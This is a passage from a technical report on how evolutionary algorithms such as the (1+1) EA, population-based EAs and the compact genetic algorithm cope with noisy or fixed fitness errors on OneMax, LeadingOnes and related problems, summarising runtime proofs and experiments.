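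Liu and colleagues show that the optimal number of scores rises with the string length, n. When a single zero is left, only one flip in n helps, so the chance of a wrong comparison has to be around 1/n or lower. Reaching 1/n takes 11 scores for n = 100, 20 for n = 1,000 and 28 for n = 10,000. They also discuss an earlier experiment that found no benefit from resampling. It used strings of only ten bits and noise with a variance of 100, so even averaging 100 scores, the most it tried, left noise as large as the difference made by one bit.

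The climber can save evaluations by keeping a running average of all the parent's scores. With four new scores per candidate in each round, the chance of a wrong comparison falls from 0.079 towards 0.023 as the parent survives more rounds. Liu and colleagues derive this by assuming that the parent's earlier scores are right on average. This assumption is slightly too favourable because the parent was selected partly on those scores, but the bias shrinks as new scores accumulate.

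### How much noise the (1+1) EA tolerates

Most of the proved limits for the (1+1) EA concern one-bit noise, a form of prior noise in which one random bit flips before scoring with probability p. When a bit flips, the climber gets the score of a neighbouring string. Otherwise the score is exact. The limits in this part assume that the climber rescores its parent every round.

The (1+1) EA optimises OneMax in polynomial time if the noise probability p is at most of order (log n)/n, but needs more than polynomial time if p grows faster. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, credits this limit to Droste and to later work by Gießen and Kötzing.

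The reason is similar to the one for the stall at 76 ones. With k zeros left, a mutation helps with probability roughly k/n, while a misread score makes the search accept a worse copy with probability roughly p. These probabilities are equal at about pn zeros. If pn is of order log n, the search stalls close enough to the optimum for a lucky run of improvements to reach it in polynomial time. If pn grows faster, such a run becomes too rare.

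LeadingOnes is far more sensitive. For p up to 1/2, Sudholt proves that the expected time is of order

n² · exp(c · min(pn², n)),

where c stands for a positive constant that may differ between the upper and lower bounds. This is polynomial only if p is at most of order (log n)/n². For n = 1,000, and ignoring constants, OneMax allows about one misread score in 145 and LeadingOnes about one in 145,000.

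For the upper bound, Sudholt assumes that every misread score forces the search to restart from scratch. The search needs order n² rounds without noise, so under this assumption it finishes only after a stretch of that length with no misread scores. The probability of such a stretch shrinks exponentially with pn².

The assumption is close to the truth on LeadingOnes, although it sounds too pessimistic. Suppose a string begins with 80 ones and a mutated copy has a zero at bit 30. If noise lowers the parent's measured score enough in that round, the copy replaces it, and the true value drops from 80 to 29. Bits 31 to 80 are still ones, but they no longer affect the score. Later mutations change them at random, and most of the old prefix is usually gone before a mutation repairs bit 30.

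Averaging repeated scores of each candidate raises both limits. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2017) shows that, with enough scores per candidate, the (1+1) EA solves both problems in polynomial time at any rate of one-bit noise. However, the OneMax proof uses 4n³ scores per candidate, which is four million for n = 100.

For LeadingOnes, Qian and colleagues' proof uses 144n⁶ scores under a related noise that, when it occurs, flips each bit with probability 1/n. The number follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a wrong comparison by the variance of the difference divided by the number of scores times its squared mean. The variance may be as large as n² and the mean as small as 1/(12n), so 144n⁶ scores reduce the bound to 1/n². These numbers are enough for a proof, but a real search may need far fewer scores.

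When noise flips each bit independently with probability q, averaging scores ranks OneMax strings correctly only if q is below 1/2. If q is very close to 1/2, the differences between the averages are too small to detect with a polynomial number of scores.

On LeadingOnes, Qian and colleagues prove that averaging keeps the running time polynomial only while q is at most of order (log n)/n. A bit can affect the score only if noise leaves every earlier bit intact. With q = 0.1, for example, the 91st bit can affect only about one score in 13,000.

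### The median instead of the mean

The climber can also compare medians, the middle values of each candidate's sorted scores. When the noise is normally distributed, the median needs about 1.57 times as many scores as the mean for the same precision. But it does much better than the mean when most scores are exact and a few are far off.

On LeadingOnes with n = 100 and one-bit noise with p = 0.1, a hill-climber may have to compare a string that has 90 leading ones with one that has 91. About one score in eleven is wrong, and a wrong score may be anywhere from zero to just below the true value. These errors give the scores a standard deviation of about 15, while the two strings' average scores differ by only 0.9. The climber would have to average about 4,500 scores of each string to reduce the chance of ranking them wrongly to 0.002.

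Nine scores of each string are enough when comparing medians. A median can be wrong only if at least five of the nine scores are wrong, and the chance of this for either string is about 0.001. If p stays below a constant less than 1/2, the number of scores needed for a reliable median grows only like log n.

The median fails when most scores are wrong. If p = 1, noise flips one bit in every evaluation. A string with 60 leading ones and a string with 80 then both have a median score between 49 and 50, because the flipped bit is among the first 50 in half of all evaluations. Their means still differ, at about 42 and 48. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how the noise behaves before choosing between the mean and the median. Scoring one candidate a few dozen times often shows whether its scores spread evenly around the middle or mostly agree, with occasional large errors.

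### Keeping the parent's first score

Rescoring the parent doubles the number of evaluations in each round. The alternative is to store the score that earned the parent its place and compare each copy against it until one matches or beats it. An ordinary hill-climber that makes no allowance for noise does this by default.

The parent's stored score tends to be too high, because a copy with a lucky error is more likely to become the parent and is then harder to replace. Arnold and Beyer, in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, call this overvaluation and calculate its size. Their (1+1)-ES, or evolution strategy, is a hill-climber for vectors of real numbers. It adds a small, normally distributed random step to every coordinate and keeps the new vector if it scores better. They analyse how it minimises the squared distance to an optimum, in the limit of very many dimensions.

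With steps of size zero, every copy is identical to its parent, and the stored score is the best score so far. Its error grows without limit, but only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. With nonzero steps, the overvaluation settles around a fixed average because true improvements occasionally reduce it.

An overvalued parent makes the search stricter. In OneMax with noise of standard deviation 1, suppose a parent with 76 ones has a stored score of 78.5. A copy with 77 ones needs an error of at least 1.5 to replace it, which has a probability of 6.7%. A copy with 75 ones needs an error of at least 3.5, which has a probability of 0.02%. The better copy is therefore nearly 300 times as likely to be accepted, compared with only about three times as likely if the parent is rescored. However, the climber also rejects 93% of the real improvements.

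Whether this is a good trade depends on the step size. Arnold and Beyer hold the noise constant after adjusting it for the number of dimensions and the distance to the optimum. When this adjusted noise strength exceeds about 1, a climber that rescores its parent moves away from the optimum on average over a wide range of step sizes. A climber that keeps the first score never has a negative expected gain. When each uses its best step size, the climber that keeps the first score gains at least as much per round as the one that rescores, and clearly more under strong noise, with half the evaluations.

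Finding that step size is difficult. Evolution strategies often use Ingo Rechenberg's rule of thumb, which enlarges the steps if more than a fifth of recent copies succeeded and shrinks them if fewer did. The rule assumes that smaller steps succeed more often. This assumption fails when the parent is overvalued, because a tiny step cannot improve on the parent enough to beat its inflated score. Above a noise strength of about 0.47, no step size reaches a success rate of a fifth. The rule then keeps shrinking the steps, which lowers the success rate further.

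Arnold and Beyer illustrate this with two runs in 40 dimensions. At noise strength 0.4, the rule works and the search keeps improving. At 0.8, the step size falls towards zero, and the search makes only two real improvements between round 500 and round 2,000.

They also calculate the ideal amount of overvaluation, which on their scale equals the square of the noise strength. A climber that never rescores its parent ends up with more than that, so they suggest that rescoring the parent occasionally may be better than doing so every round or never. Averaging several scores of each copy helps only when the noise is strong. One score per copy is best up to a noise strength of 1.44, two are best up to 1.90, and ten are best only from about 3.75.

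### Ignoring the noise on LeadingOnes

Most theorists nevertheless had their algorithms rescore the parent, so that one lucky score would not block the search. But Antipov and Doerr (2025) prove in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that a (1+1) EA that keeps the parent's first score solves LeadingOnes in order n² rounds, even if noise affects a constant fraction of all scores.

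Antipov and Doerr give an example of why this works. Suppose n = 100, the parent's first 50 bits are ones, and its stored score is correct at 50. A mutation turns bit 25 into a zero, but noise flips that bit back during scoring, so the copy scores 50 and replaces the parent even though its true value is 24.

If the climber keeps the parent's score of 50, it will reject almost any later copy that damages bits 26 to 50, because such a copy scores less than 50. These bits therefore stay in place until a mutation repairs bit 25. If the climber rescores the parent, it soon gets a score of 24. It then accepts copies with damage in bits 26 to 50, and it loses most of the 1s there long before it repairs bit 25.

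The simplest version of the proof uses one-bit noise with probability p < 1 and mutations that flip exactly one bit. At the start of any round, the parent's stored score is correct, too high or too low. Antipov and Doerr bound the chance of moving between these three states.

| Change in the stored score | What has to happen | Chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to too high | Noise flips exactly the zero that would have lowered the copy's score | at most p/n |
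| Correct to too low | Mutation flips the first zero, then noise lowers the copy's score | at most p/n |
| Too high to correct | Mutation flips the hidden zero, and noise does not occur | at least (1 − p)/n |
| Too low to correct | Mutation makes a copy at least as good as the stored score, and noise does not occur | at least (1 − p)/n |

Errors and repairs both have chances of order 1/n. An incorrect score lasts n/(1 − p) rounds on average at most, but from the correct state it arises with a probability of at most 2p/n per round. The average time from one round with a correct score to the next is therefore at most

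1 + (2p/n)·n/(1 − p) = (1 + p)/(1 − p),

which does not depend on n. The stored score never falls, so whenever it is correct, the true value is at least as high as the last time it was correct. From a correct state, the search gains at least one leading one with probability at least (1 − p)/n, by flipping the first zero and scoring the copy without noise. It has at most n such gains to make, each of which takes at most n/(1 − p) attempts on average. Multiplying the three factors gives

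(1 + p)·n²/(1 − p)²

rounds, plus a small term for the start. This is 1.4n² for p = 0.1 and 6n² for p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, the (1+1) EA with rescoring needs exponential time.

If the noise can flip several bits at once, the stored score may hide several zeros. A state with k hidden zeros takes time of order nᵏ to repair but arises with probability of order 1/nᵏ, so on average it adds only a bounded amount of time. The proof here requires the noise to flip fewer bits on average than mutation does. The highest noise rate it covers is about 0.39 flipped bits per evaluation, with mutation flipping about 1.4.

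In experiments, the method worked with more noise than that. Antipov and Doerr ran both versions 128 times for each setting, on strings of up to 512 bits, with a limit of 100n² rounds. When noise flipped an average of 1/n bits per evaluation, the climber that kept the first score needed about 0.86n² rounds, the same as without noise. At n = 512, the rescoring climber never finished, and its best string averaged 0.59n leading ones.

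With an average of one flipped bit per evaluation, about 63% of evaluations contain at least one flip. The climber that kept the first score still finished within the limit in all but one run, although its times varied widely. In that run, with n = 256, the stored score hid three zeros, and the search needed 9.1 million rounds, about 1.4 times the limit. At n = 512, the rescoring climber's best strings averaged fewer than 0.1n leading ones.

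### Why the two results differ

The two papers agree that keeping a solution's first score can work better than rescoring it in every round, and that it takes half as many evaluations. They differ on how much harm an inflated score does, mostly because they study different kinds of noise and different problems.

| | Arnold and Beyer | Antipov and Doerr |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | squared distance to the optimum | LeadingOnes |
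| Noise | a normal error in every score | some scores are those of a nearby string |
| Mutation | step size has to adapt during the search | fixed rate |
| Measure of success | average gain per round | rounds until the optimum |
| When the climber keeps the first score | never a lower gain at the best step size, but steps may shrink to nothing under the one-fifth rule | order n² rounds at a constant noise rate |

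Under the noise that Antipov and Doerr study, an inflated score is always the true score of another string, usually one or two flips away. The search can correct the error by finding that string. No score can exceed n, and the optimum scores n whenever noise doesn't change it, so an inflated score can never make the optimum impossible to accept.

Normal noise gives no such guarantee. On OneMax with n = 100 and noise of standard deviation 1, a string with 99 ones may have a stored score of 102, although the highest true score is 100. The optimum then replaces it only if its own evaluation error is at least +2, which happens 2.3% of the time. Random local search has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the optimum from that string in each round, so the replacement takes about 4,400 rounds on average.

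Accepting a worse copy also does more damage on LeadingOnes, where a single mistake can expose half of the string to random change, than on OneMax with one-bit flips, where it loses only a single 1-bit. A strict climber therefore has much to gain on LeadingOnes. Antipov and Doerr expect their result to extend to other problems because their explanation does not depend on LeadingOnes. It does require mutation to vary more than the noise, so that repairing an inflated score is more likely than creating another.

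Stored scores do the most harm when some candidates are noisier than others. Sudholt describes an ant colony algorithm that looks for the shortest path under random traffic delays, building routes by reinforcing the best ones found so far. A route with very variable delays will sometimes be unusually fast, and the algorithm keeps the score from that one fast trip. It therefore favours risky routes and can take exponential time. Rescoring the best route in every round solves the problem.

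The instruction search from the start of the report is closer to these harder cases than to LeadingOnes, because nearly every score contains some fresh noise. An instruction that produces erratic answers is more likely to get a very high score by chance, so keeping the first score would favour such instructions. Occasional rescoring, as Arnold and Beyer suggest, limits this bias and takes few extra evaluations. A running average of the parent's scores limits it further.

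## How populations and crossover average out noise

A single hill-climber has to re-evaluate every candidate whose score needs to be reliable. An algorithm that makes many offspring in each round automatically gets some of this protection against noise, because several offspring are usually identical to the parent. Crossover also helps because, when two strings differ in many bits, one noisy comparison between them gives a little information about each of those bits.

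### Many copies of the parent

With a mutation rate of 1/n, about 37% of the offspring in a (1+λ) EA are exact copies of the parent. Suppose noise falsifies each score with probability p. If the parent gets a falsely low score but one of its copies gets a correct one, the copy can win the round and the search loses nothing. The danger arises only when noise falsifies the parent's score and the scores of all its copies. Sudholt (2018), in *On the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, calculates the probability of this as

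p·[1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ·(1 − p)]^λ.

The product inside the brackets is the chance that a given offspring is a copy and gets a correct score. For n = 100 and p = 0.5, the formula gives 6.6% per round with ten offspring and 0.5% with 23.

The search can also lose ground when mutation damages an offspring and noise happens to hide the damage. For that, noise has to flip a particular bit, so it is rare. With at least 3.42 log₂ n offspring, all such accidents together have a probability of order p/n per round, compared with order p for the (1+1) EA. The (1+λ) EA also needs fewer rounds on LeadingOnes, of order n²/λ instead of n². The expected number of accidents in a run therefore falls from order pn² to order pn/λ, and Sudholt proves that the number of evaluations is at most of order

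n²·exp(c·pn/λ)

for p up to 1/2 and λ up to order n. For n = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the (1+1) EA could afford one false score in 145,000. With 34 offspring per round, the figure is about one in four.

An earlier proof by Christian Gießen and Timo Kötzing required at least 72 log n offspring and covered noise only up to p = 0.028/n. For n = 1,000, that means about 500 offspring and at most one false score in 36,000. Sudholt has no matching lower bound, so offspring populations may tolerate more noise than his result guarantees.

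### OneMax at a constant noise rate

On OneMax, a few offspring are enough to remove the effect of noise on the order of the runtime. Antipov and colleagues study noise that flips each bit with probability q/n before scoring, while mutation flips each bit with probability χ/n. They prove that if λ is at least C ln n, both the (1+λ) EA and the (1,λ) EA need at most order

n log n + nλ·(log log λ)/(log λ)

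evaluations for any constant q. When λ is of order log n, this is n log n, the same as for the (1+1) EA without noise.

The proof reasons backwards from the measured score, which is the exact value of a hidden string produced by applying noise to the offspring's bits. Wherever this string differs from the parent, either mutation or noise flipped the bit, and the chance that it was mutation is about χ/(χ + q). If the two rates are equal and the winner appears to have two more ones than its parent, one of them is real on average. The search therefore keeps a fixed share of its apparent progress, much as in the shrinkage formula.

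The apparent progress is reliable because the winner looks worse than the parent only if all λ offspring do. With C ln n offspring, the probability of that is at most 1/n². The remaining loss occurs when mutation and noise flip the same bit, which hides the damage. This loss is at most about qχ/n ones per round, which is less than the search gains even close to the optimum.

The constant C depends heavily on the noise. With χ = 1 and n = 100, the formula in the proof requires about 20 offspring for q = 0.01, 63 for q = 1 and 500 for q = 3. The constant factor can therefore be large in practice, even with no asymptotic loss.

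In experiments, Antipov and colleagues found that the (1+λ) EA also worked with fewer offspring than the proof requires. With q = 0.01 and only ln n offspring, less than a quarter of the required number, it clearly beat the (1+1) EA even at n = 64, where it had four offspring, and its advantage grew with n. They also compared plus and comma selection at q = 1, with 14 ln n offspring and strings of up to 16,384 bits. Over 100 runs per setting, the difference between the two averages was very small compared with the variation between runs, so keeping the parent had no noticeable effect with this many offspring.

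The previous result for the (1+λ) EA on OneMax, also by Gießen and Kötzing, covered one-bit noise with probability q. It required order (n log n)/q offspring and guaranteed only order n²λ/q evaluations, which is at least n³ log n. Both figures grow as the noise gets weaker, which suggests a limit of the proof technique rather than the algorithm. Antipov and colleagues expect their own method to work for one-bit noise too, but they have not proved it.

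### When mutation outruns selection

Gießen and Kötzing found that keeping several parents, as the (μ+1) EA does, also helps against one-bit noise. A larger population is more likely to contain a poor string that correctly scores low, so the algorithm deletes that string instead of a good one. A population of order (log n)/q is enough for OneMax.

The main negative result in *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2015) is that a (μ+1) EA with any population size polynomial in n almost certainly fails to find the optimum of OneMax in polynomial time if the Gaussian noise has variance σ² of at least n³.

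The proof compares how fast good strings multiply with how fast they disappear. The algorithm picks each string as a parent with probability 1/μ, and about 37% of the copies of a nearly optimal string keep its number of ones. If deletion were uniformly random, each string would disappear with probability 1/(μ + 1) per round. Friedrich and colleagues show that under this noise even the best strings disappear at least half that often. Since 0.37 is less than 0.5, good strings disappear faster than copying replaces them, and improvements from slightly worse strings are too rare to make up the difference.

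For n = 100, the condition means noise with a standard deviation of at least 1,000, ten times the gap between the best and the worst string. The theorem is about extreme noise, and it does not show that the algorithm copes with milder noise. The published version, *The Benefit of Recombination in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2015), attributes the failure to mutation's bias towards strings with equal numbers of ones and zeros, which determines where the population goes when selection is nearly random.

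Some searches can handle noise without crossover. Duc-Cuong Dang and Per Kristian Lehre showed in 2015 that a non-elitist population can handle Gaussian noise of any strength in polynomial time if it mutates rarely enough. Their algorithm is the genetic algorithm with tournament selection described earlier, but with mutation alone.

Lehre and Qin (2022), in *More Precise Runtime Analyses of Non-elitist Evolutionary Algorithms in Uncertain Environments*, work out how rarely. Suppose a better string beats a worse one with probability 1/2 + θ. One of the few best strings in a population takes part in two tournaments per generation on average, so it becomes a parent about 1 + 2θ times. With a mutation rate of χ/n, a fraction e^(−χ) of its offspring are exact copies. The number of good strings can grow only if (1 + 2θ)·e^(−χ) is greater than 1, which means

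χ < ln(1 + 2θ).

With exact scores, θ is 1/2 and the limit on χ is 0.69. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, a string with one more 1-bit than its opponent wins 52.8% of the time, so the limit falls to about 0.055, or an average of one flipped bit per 18 offspring. Lehre and Qin's proof uses a more cautious estimate of θ, which lowers the limit to one flipped bit per 80 offspring.

Rare mutation makes the search slow. Dang and Lehre's bound for OneMax grows with the seventh power of σ. Lehre and Qin's bound, with the smallest population it allows, grows with only about the fourth power, ignoring logarithmic factors.

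The same algorithm does much better under one-bit noise. It solves LeadingOnes in order n² evaluations at any constant noise probability below 1, with a population of order log n and a suitable constant χ. Antipov and Doerr proved the same order for a climber that keeps its parent's first score.

### One update of the compact genetic algorithm

The compact genetic algorithm avoids the pull of mutation because it generates strings only by sampling from stored probabilities. After each comparison, it shifts these probabilities in steps of 1/K. Friedrich and colleagues regard this as a form of crossover in which all K members of a population contribute to each new string.

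Suppose n = 100 and every probability is still 1/2. The algorithm draws one string with 53 ones and another with 48. They differ at 51 positions, and the first string has a one at 28 of them. With noise of standard deviation 10, the first string gets the higher score 64% of the time. In that case 28 probabilities rise by 1/K and 23 fall by 1/K, so their sum rises by 5/K. In the other 36% of cases, the changes are reversed and the sum falls by 5/K. On average, the sum rises by 1.4/K.

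This single comparison moves 23 probabilities the wrong way even when the better string wins. The errors cancel only over many comparisons. When two random strings differ at a given bit, the one with a 1 there wins about 52.5% of the time with noise and 55.6% without it. Even the noiseless rate is close to 50% because the other 99 bits also affect which string wins.

A hill climber that changes one bit is subject to the same noise but no interference from other bits, and its comparison is correct 52.8% of the time. Its two evaluations provide information about only that bit, whereas two evaluations in the compact genetic algorithm provide almost equally reliable information about each of about 50 bits. This difference explains most of the advantage of crossover on noisy OneMax.

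The step size 1/K has to be small enough for the averaging to work. If K is too small, a run of unlucky comparisons can push a probability to zero. The algorithm then never draws a one at that position again. Friedrich and colleagues prove that if K grows faster than σ²√n log n, the algorithm finds the optimum with a probability that approaches 1, within order

K·σ²·√n·log(Kn)

rounds. They call this graceful scaling, which means that the number of evaluations is at most a polynomial in n and the noise variance.

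The compact genetic algorithm may have failed in the OneMax tests mentioned earlier because the proof uses a cautiously large value of K. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe (2023), in *Evolutionary and Estimation of Distribution Algorithms for … Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, set K to 7σ²√n log n, which is about 32,000 for n = 100 and σ = 10. At the average rate of progress from the starting point, raising all the probabilities from 1/2 to 1 would take more than a million evaluations, but the budget was about 94,000.

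A rough calculation suggests that a much smaller K would be enough. If each probability moves up in 52.5% of its changes, the chance that it reaches zero before one is 7% for K = 50, 0.6% for K = 100 and 0.004% for K = 200. With K = 200, the search would probably lose none of the 100 bits and finish in roughly 20,000 evaluations. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2020) also reports experiments in which values of K much smaller than the proven ones were enough. It proposes a version of the algorithm that restarts with a larger K when random drift has probably spoiled the current run, so the designer does not need to know the noise level.

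Friedrich and colleagues have a simpler scheme for noise of unknown variance. They assume a variance of 1, run the algorithm for as long as it should need at that variance, and double the assumed variance after each failure. This requires someone to recognise the solution when it appears, which is often impossible with a noisy score.

Another improvement gets more comparisons from the same evaluations. In *Efficient Noisy Optimisation with the Sliding Window Compact Genetic Algorithm*, Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017) draw more than two strings per round and compare every pair, so ten scores give 45 comparisons instead of five. A second version draws one new string at a time and compares it with a window of recent ones. Both versions clearly outperformed the original algorithm on two noisy test problems. However, comparisons that share a score also share its error, so 45 of them average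 out noise less well than 45 independent comparisons would.

### Crossover between real parents

The compact genetic algorithm is only a model of crossover, since it keeps no population. In a short abstract, Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2016) conjectured that genetic algorithms with ordinary crossover also scale gracefully with noise.

Adam Prügel-Bennett, Jonathan Rowe and Jonathan Shapiro had already given a proof for one such algorithm, the paired-crossover EA, in 2015. The algorithm crosses two parents to make two children, keeps the child with the higher score, and repeats this until the next population is full. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe report that the proof covers OneMax with σ = √n. A population of order √n log n finds the optimum in order n(log n)² evaluations, and a larger constant in the population size makes failure less likely. They add that the argument extends to stronger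 noise.

The population has to be large for the same reason that K does. Once every member has a zero at some position, crossover cannot put a one back there. The proof doesn't settle the conjecture for genetic algorithms that also mutate, where mutation again pulls members towards equal numbers of ones and zeros.

Evolution strategies, which search vectors of real numbers, use a different form of crossover, averaging. In each round, the search creates λ candidates by adding a separate random step to its current vector for each one, then moves to the average of the μ candidates with the best scores. Suppose three selected steps each go 1 unit towards the optimum and 6 units sideways, in unrelated directions. Their average still goes 1 unit towards the optimum but only about 3.5 units sideways, because the sideways parts partly cancel, an effect theorists call genetic repair.

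Genetic repair helps against noise mainly by making larger steps affordable. Larger steps produce larger true differences between offspring, which stand out better from the noise. When the search minimises the squared distance to an optimum in very many dimensions, its average gain per round is

c·d²/√(d² + σ²) − d²/(2μ),

where d is the step size and σ the noise strength, on the same scale as in Arnold and Beyer's analysis of the climber. The constant c measures how far the selected offspring stand out from the rest. It is 1.54 for the best of ten and 1.07 for the average of the best three. The second term is the cost of sideways movement, and averaging divides it by μ.

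| Noise strength | Best gain per round, moving to the best of ten | Best gain per round, averaging the best three of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.79 |

At a noise strength of 3, the search that averages three parents does best with steps about seven times as large as those of the search that follows only the winner. Without noise, a plain climber does slightly better than either, gaining about 0.20 per evaluation compared with 0.17 for the search that averages three parents.

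### A larger population or more rescoring

A designer with a fixed number of evaluations can use them to test more candidates or to score each candidate more times. In the earlier calculation, random local search on a 100-bit OneMax needed 13,200 evaluations, with nine scores per candidate and noise of standard deviation σ = 1. To stay as reliable at a higher σ, it needs 9σ² scores per candidate. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe measured how many evaluations the paired-crossover EA needs on the same problem, and set their budgets at twice the average.

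| Noise, σ | Scores per candidate for the climber | Evaluations, climber with rescoring | Evaluations, paired-crossover EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13,200 | 19,200 |
| 2 | 36 | 53,000 | 20,500 |
| 5 | 225 | 330,000 | 28,400 |
| 10 | 900 | 1,320,000 | 46,800 |

The climber needs fewer evaluations than the paired-crossover EA at σ = 1, but 28 times as many at σ = 10. With the full budget of 94,000 evaluations at σ = 10, the climber's best fixed number of scores per candidate is about 250, which gets it to about 81 ones on average. The EA typically finds all 100 in half that budget. A climber that reused its parent's earlier scores or adjusted the number of scores during the run would do better, but probably still wouldn't match the EA.

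The mathematical bounds also favour crossover over rescoring. Rescoring in general multiplies the number of evaluations a search needs by about σ² and a logarithm. Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe calculate that even the fastest known algorithm for OneMax would need order σ²n evaluations with rescoring. At σ² = n this is n², compared with n(log n)² for paired crossover. They also cite a voting algorithm with a proven bound of order σ² log n for strong noise. It can use so few evaluations because each one contributes to the estimate of every bit.

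Friedrich and colleagues compared the compact genetic algorithm with a hill climber that used rescoring on noisy OneMax, running each 100 times per noise level at n = 100. The compact genetic algorithm was about ten times faster. But OneMax suits crossover unusually well, because every bit always contributes to the score, independently of the others. On LeadingOnes, comparing two strings gives no information about the bits that come after the first zero in both.

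Populations can also succeed where averaging gives no information. Under symmetric noise, a candidate's score is V with probability 1 − q and C − V with probability q, for some constant C. At q = 1/2, every candidate has the same average score, C/2, so a climber can't find the better candidate by comparing averages, however many scores it takes. Lehre and Qin cite proofs that a (1+λ) EA with 8 log n offspring still solves OneMax when C = 0, using on the order of n(log n)² evaluations.

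The reason is that false scores are then negative and correct ones positive. The (1+λ) EA selects the highest score in each round, and with enough copies at least one usually has a correct score. A climber could use this too, by comparing each candidate's highest score instead of its mean. Antipov and colleagues consider this noise model quite artificial and doubt that the results extend to more common kinds of noise.

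### Noisy problems beyond OneMax

Aishwaryaprajna and Rowe first tested six algorithms on OneMax and on a version of it with random weights between 1 and 100. Only the paired-crossover EA and UMDA, which redraws each population from the bit frequencies of the better half, coped with the noise on both problems. The test favoured paired crossover somewhat, since they based the budget on its runtime and ran the other algorithms with settings from conservative proofs. The six did not include a hill climber with rescoring.

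They then tried the two successful algorithms on harder problems with 50 to 200 bits.

| Problem | Where the noise enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subset sum: choose numbers that add up to a target | the final score | both find the optimum, UMDA faster |
| Knapsack: choose the most valuable items within a weight limit | the final score | good but not optimal solutions, UMDA slightly better under strong noise |
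| Knapsack | the weight check and the value | UMDA finds better solutions, and sooner |
| Set cover: cover 100 elements with as few sets as possible | the number of sets and the check on each element | both do badly even under weak noise |
| Set cover with a penalty for uncovered elements | the final score | both cope, UMDA usually better |

The two versions of set cover have the same true objective, and the difference between them probably comes from how noise enters the check. In the version that fails, the algorithm counts how many chosen sets contain an element, adds normal noise, and treats the element as covered if the noisy count is at least 1. If exactly one chosen set contains the element, the noisy count falls below 1 half the time, however weak the noise is. If two sets contain it, weak noise almost never pushes the count below 1.

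The search therefore prefers solutions that cover elements twice, which need more sets than necessary. The noise is new in every evaluation and averages zero, but its effect on the count of uncovered elements does not average zero. It leaves an error in the average count that is fixed for each candidate and differs between candidates, so neither a larger population nor more rescoring can average it out.

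## Fixed errors and the cost of always keeping the best

A hill-climber that rescores its parent under fresh noise keeps moving even after it has stopped improving. If the error is fixed, rescoring the parent gives the same score, so the climber stops permanently at the first string that outscores all its neighbours, even if that string is poor.

### How a climber collects error

Friedrich and colleagues prove that random local search makes almost no progress on rugged OneMax when the errors follow a geometric distribution. In rugged OneMax, each string has its own independent error. With a geometric distribution, each error is a positive integer that is at least k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), so its mean is 1/p.

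Suppose the current string has error X. A copy with one more 1 scores higher if its own error is greater than X − 1. Geometric errors are memoryless, so errors above any given value exceed it by 1/p on average. If such a copy replaces the current string, its error therefore averages X − 1 + 1/p. A copy with one fewer 1 needs an error above X + 1, so its average error on replacing the string is higher. Each accepted step adds at least 1/p − 1 to the expected error and at most one point to the true value.

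(This holds for steps that raise the score. The algorithm also accepts ties, which the proof overlooks, and they lower the minimum to 1/p − 2. The error still grows on average for p up to 1/2, because some accepted copies lose a 1, so the conclusion stands.)

As the error grows, fewer neighbours can match it. For p = 1/3 and n = 1,000, the proof's bound of log² n accepted steps is 48, and by then the expected error in the proof is about 50 or more. The chance that any of the 1,000 neighbours has an error large enough to compete is about four in a million.

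A typical climb ends much sooner. A rough calculation for the same case suggests that a climber starting from 500 ones accepts about ten steps. About 69% of those steps gain a 1 and the rest lose one, so the climber stops with about 504 ones. Its score has risen by about 20 points, but only about four of those points come from the added ones.

The (1+1) EA can flip several bits at once, so it might jump past a false peak. Friedrich and colleagues extend the result to this algorithm for any polynomial number of steps, but they need larger errors, with a mean of at least 2 log n (about 14 points for n = 1,000).

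### The tail decides how far the climber gets

Evolutionary biologists had already analysed the same model, which they call the rough Mount Fuji landscape. They use it for populations in which mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next appears, so the population moves like a single hill-climber. Park, Szendro and colleagues (2014), in *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes*, calculate how many steps such a climber takes before it stops. The table gives their results for long strings when the climber starts with half its bits correct and each further correct bit adds one point.

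| Distribution of the frozen error | Accepted steps before the climber stops |
|---|---|
| Tail heavier than exponential, such as a power law | order log n |
| Exponential, with a mean above 0.83 points | order log n |
| Exponential, with a mean below 0.83 points | order n |
| Tail lighter than exponential, such as normal | order n |

(The paper's closing summary swaps the heavy and light tails by mistake. Its derivation and simulations agree with the table.)

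The reason is how far, on average, a large error exceeds the level it has to beat. This excess is constant for exponential and geometric errors. It grows with the level for heavy-tailed errors, so each accepted error makes the next one larger. For normal errors it shrinks as the level rises. With a standard deviation of 1, errors above 1 exceed it by 0.53 on average, and errors above 3 exceed it by 0.28. A real gain of one point then outweighs the excess, and the climber's error stops growing.

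Heavy tails therefore do harm here, as they do in the single large selection that Kwa and colleagues studied, though for a different reason. Park and colleagues also point to a proof that, in long strings, a path of single-bit changes that each raise the score almost certainly leads to the all-ones string. But with heavy-tailed errors, a climber has practically no chance of following that path.

The table shows a limit to how far the result for geometric errors extends. If the errors are normal with a fixed variance, a climber on a long enough string should correct a constant share of the bits. Friedrich and colleagues' theorem for normal errors assumes a variance that grows with n, and even then shows only that random local search has at least a constant chance of never reaching 3n/4 ones.

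A climber that always moves to the best neighbour gets stuck sooner. If the scores are pure error, a climber that moves to a random better neighbour takes about ln n + 0.1 steps before getting stuck, or 7.0 for n = 1,000. *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes* (2014) cites a result that always moving to the best neighbour gives only about 1.72 steps, however long the string is. The best of 1,000 neighbours already has an error near the top of the range, so hardly any string next to it can score higher.

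*Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape* (2015) shows that a steeper true slope does not always let this greedier climber take more steps. For one type of error distribution, the number of steps can both rise and fall as the slope gets steeper, if the climber starts close enough to the true optimum.

### Why random search beat the hill-climbers

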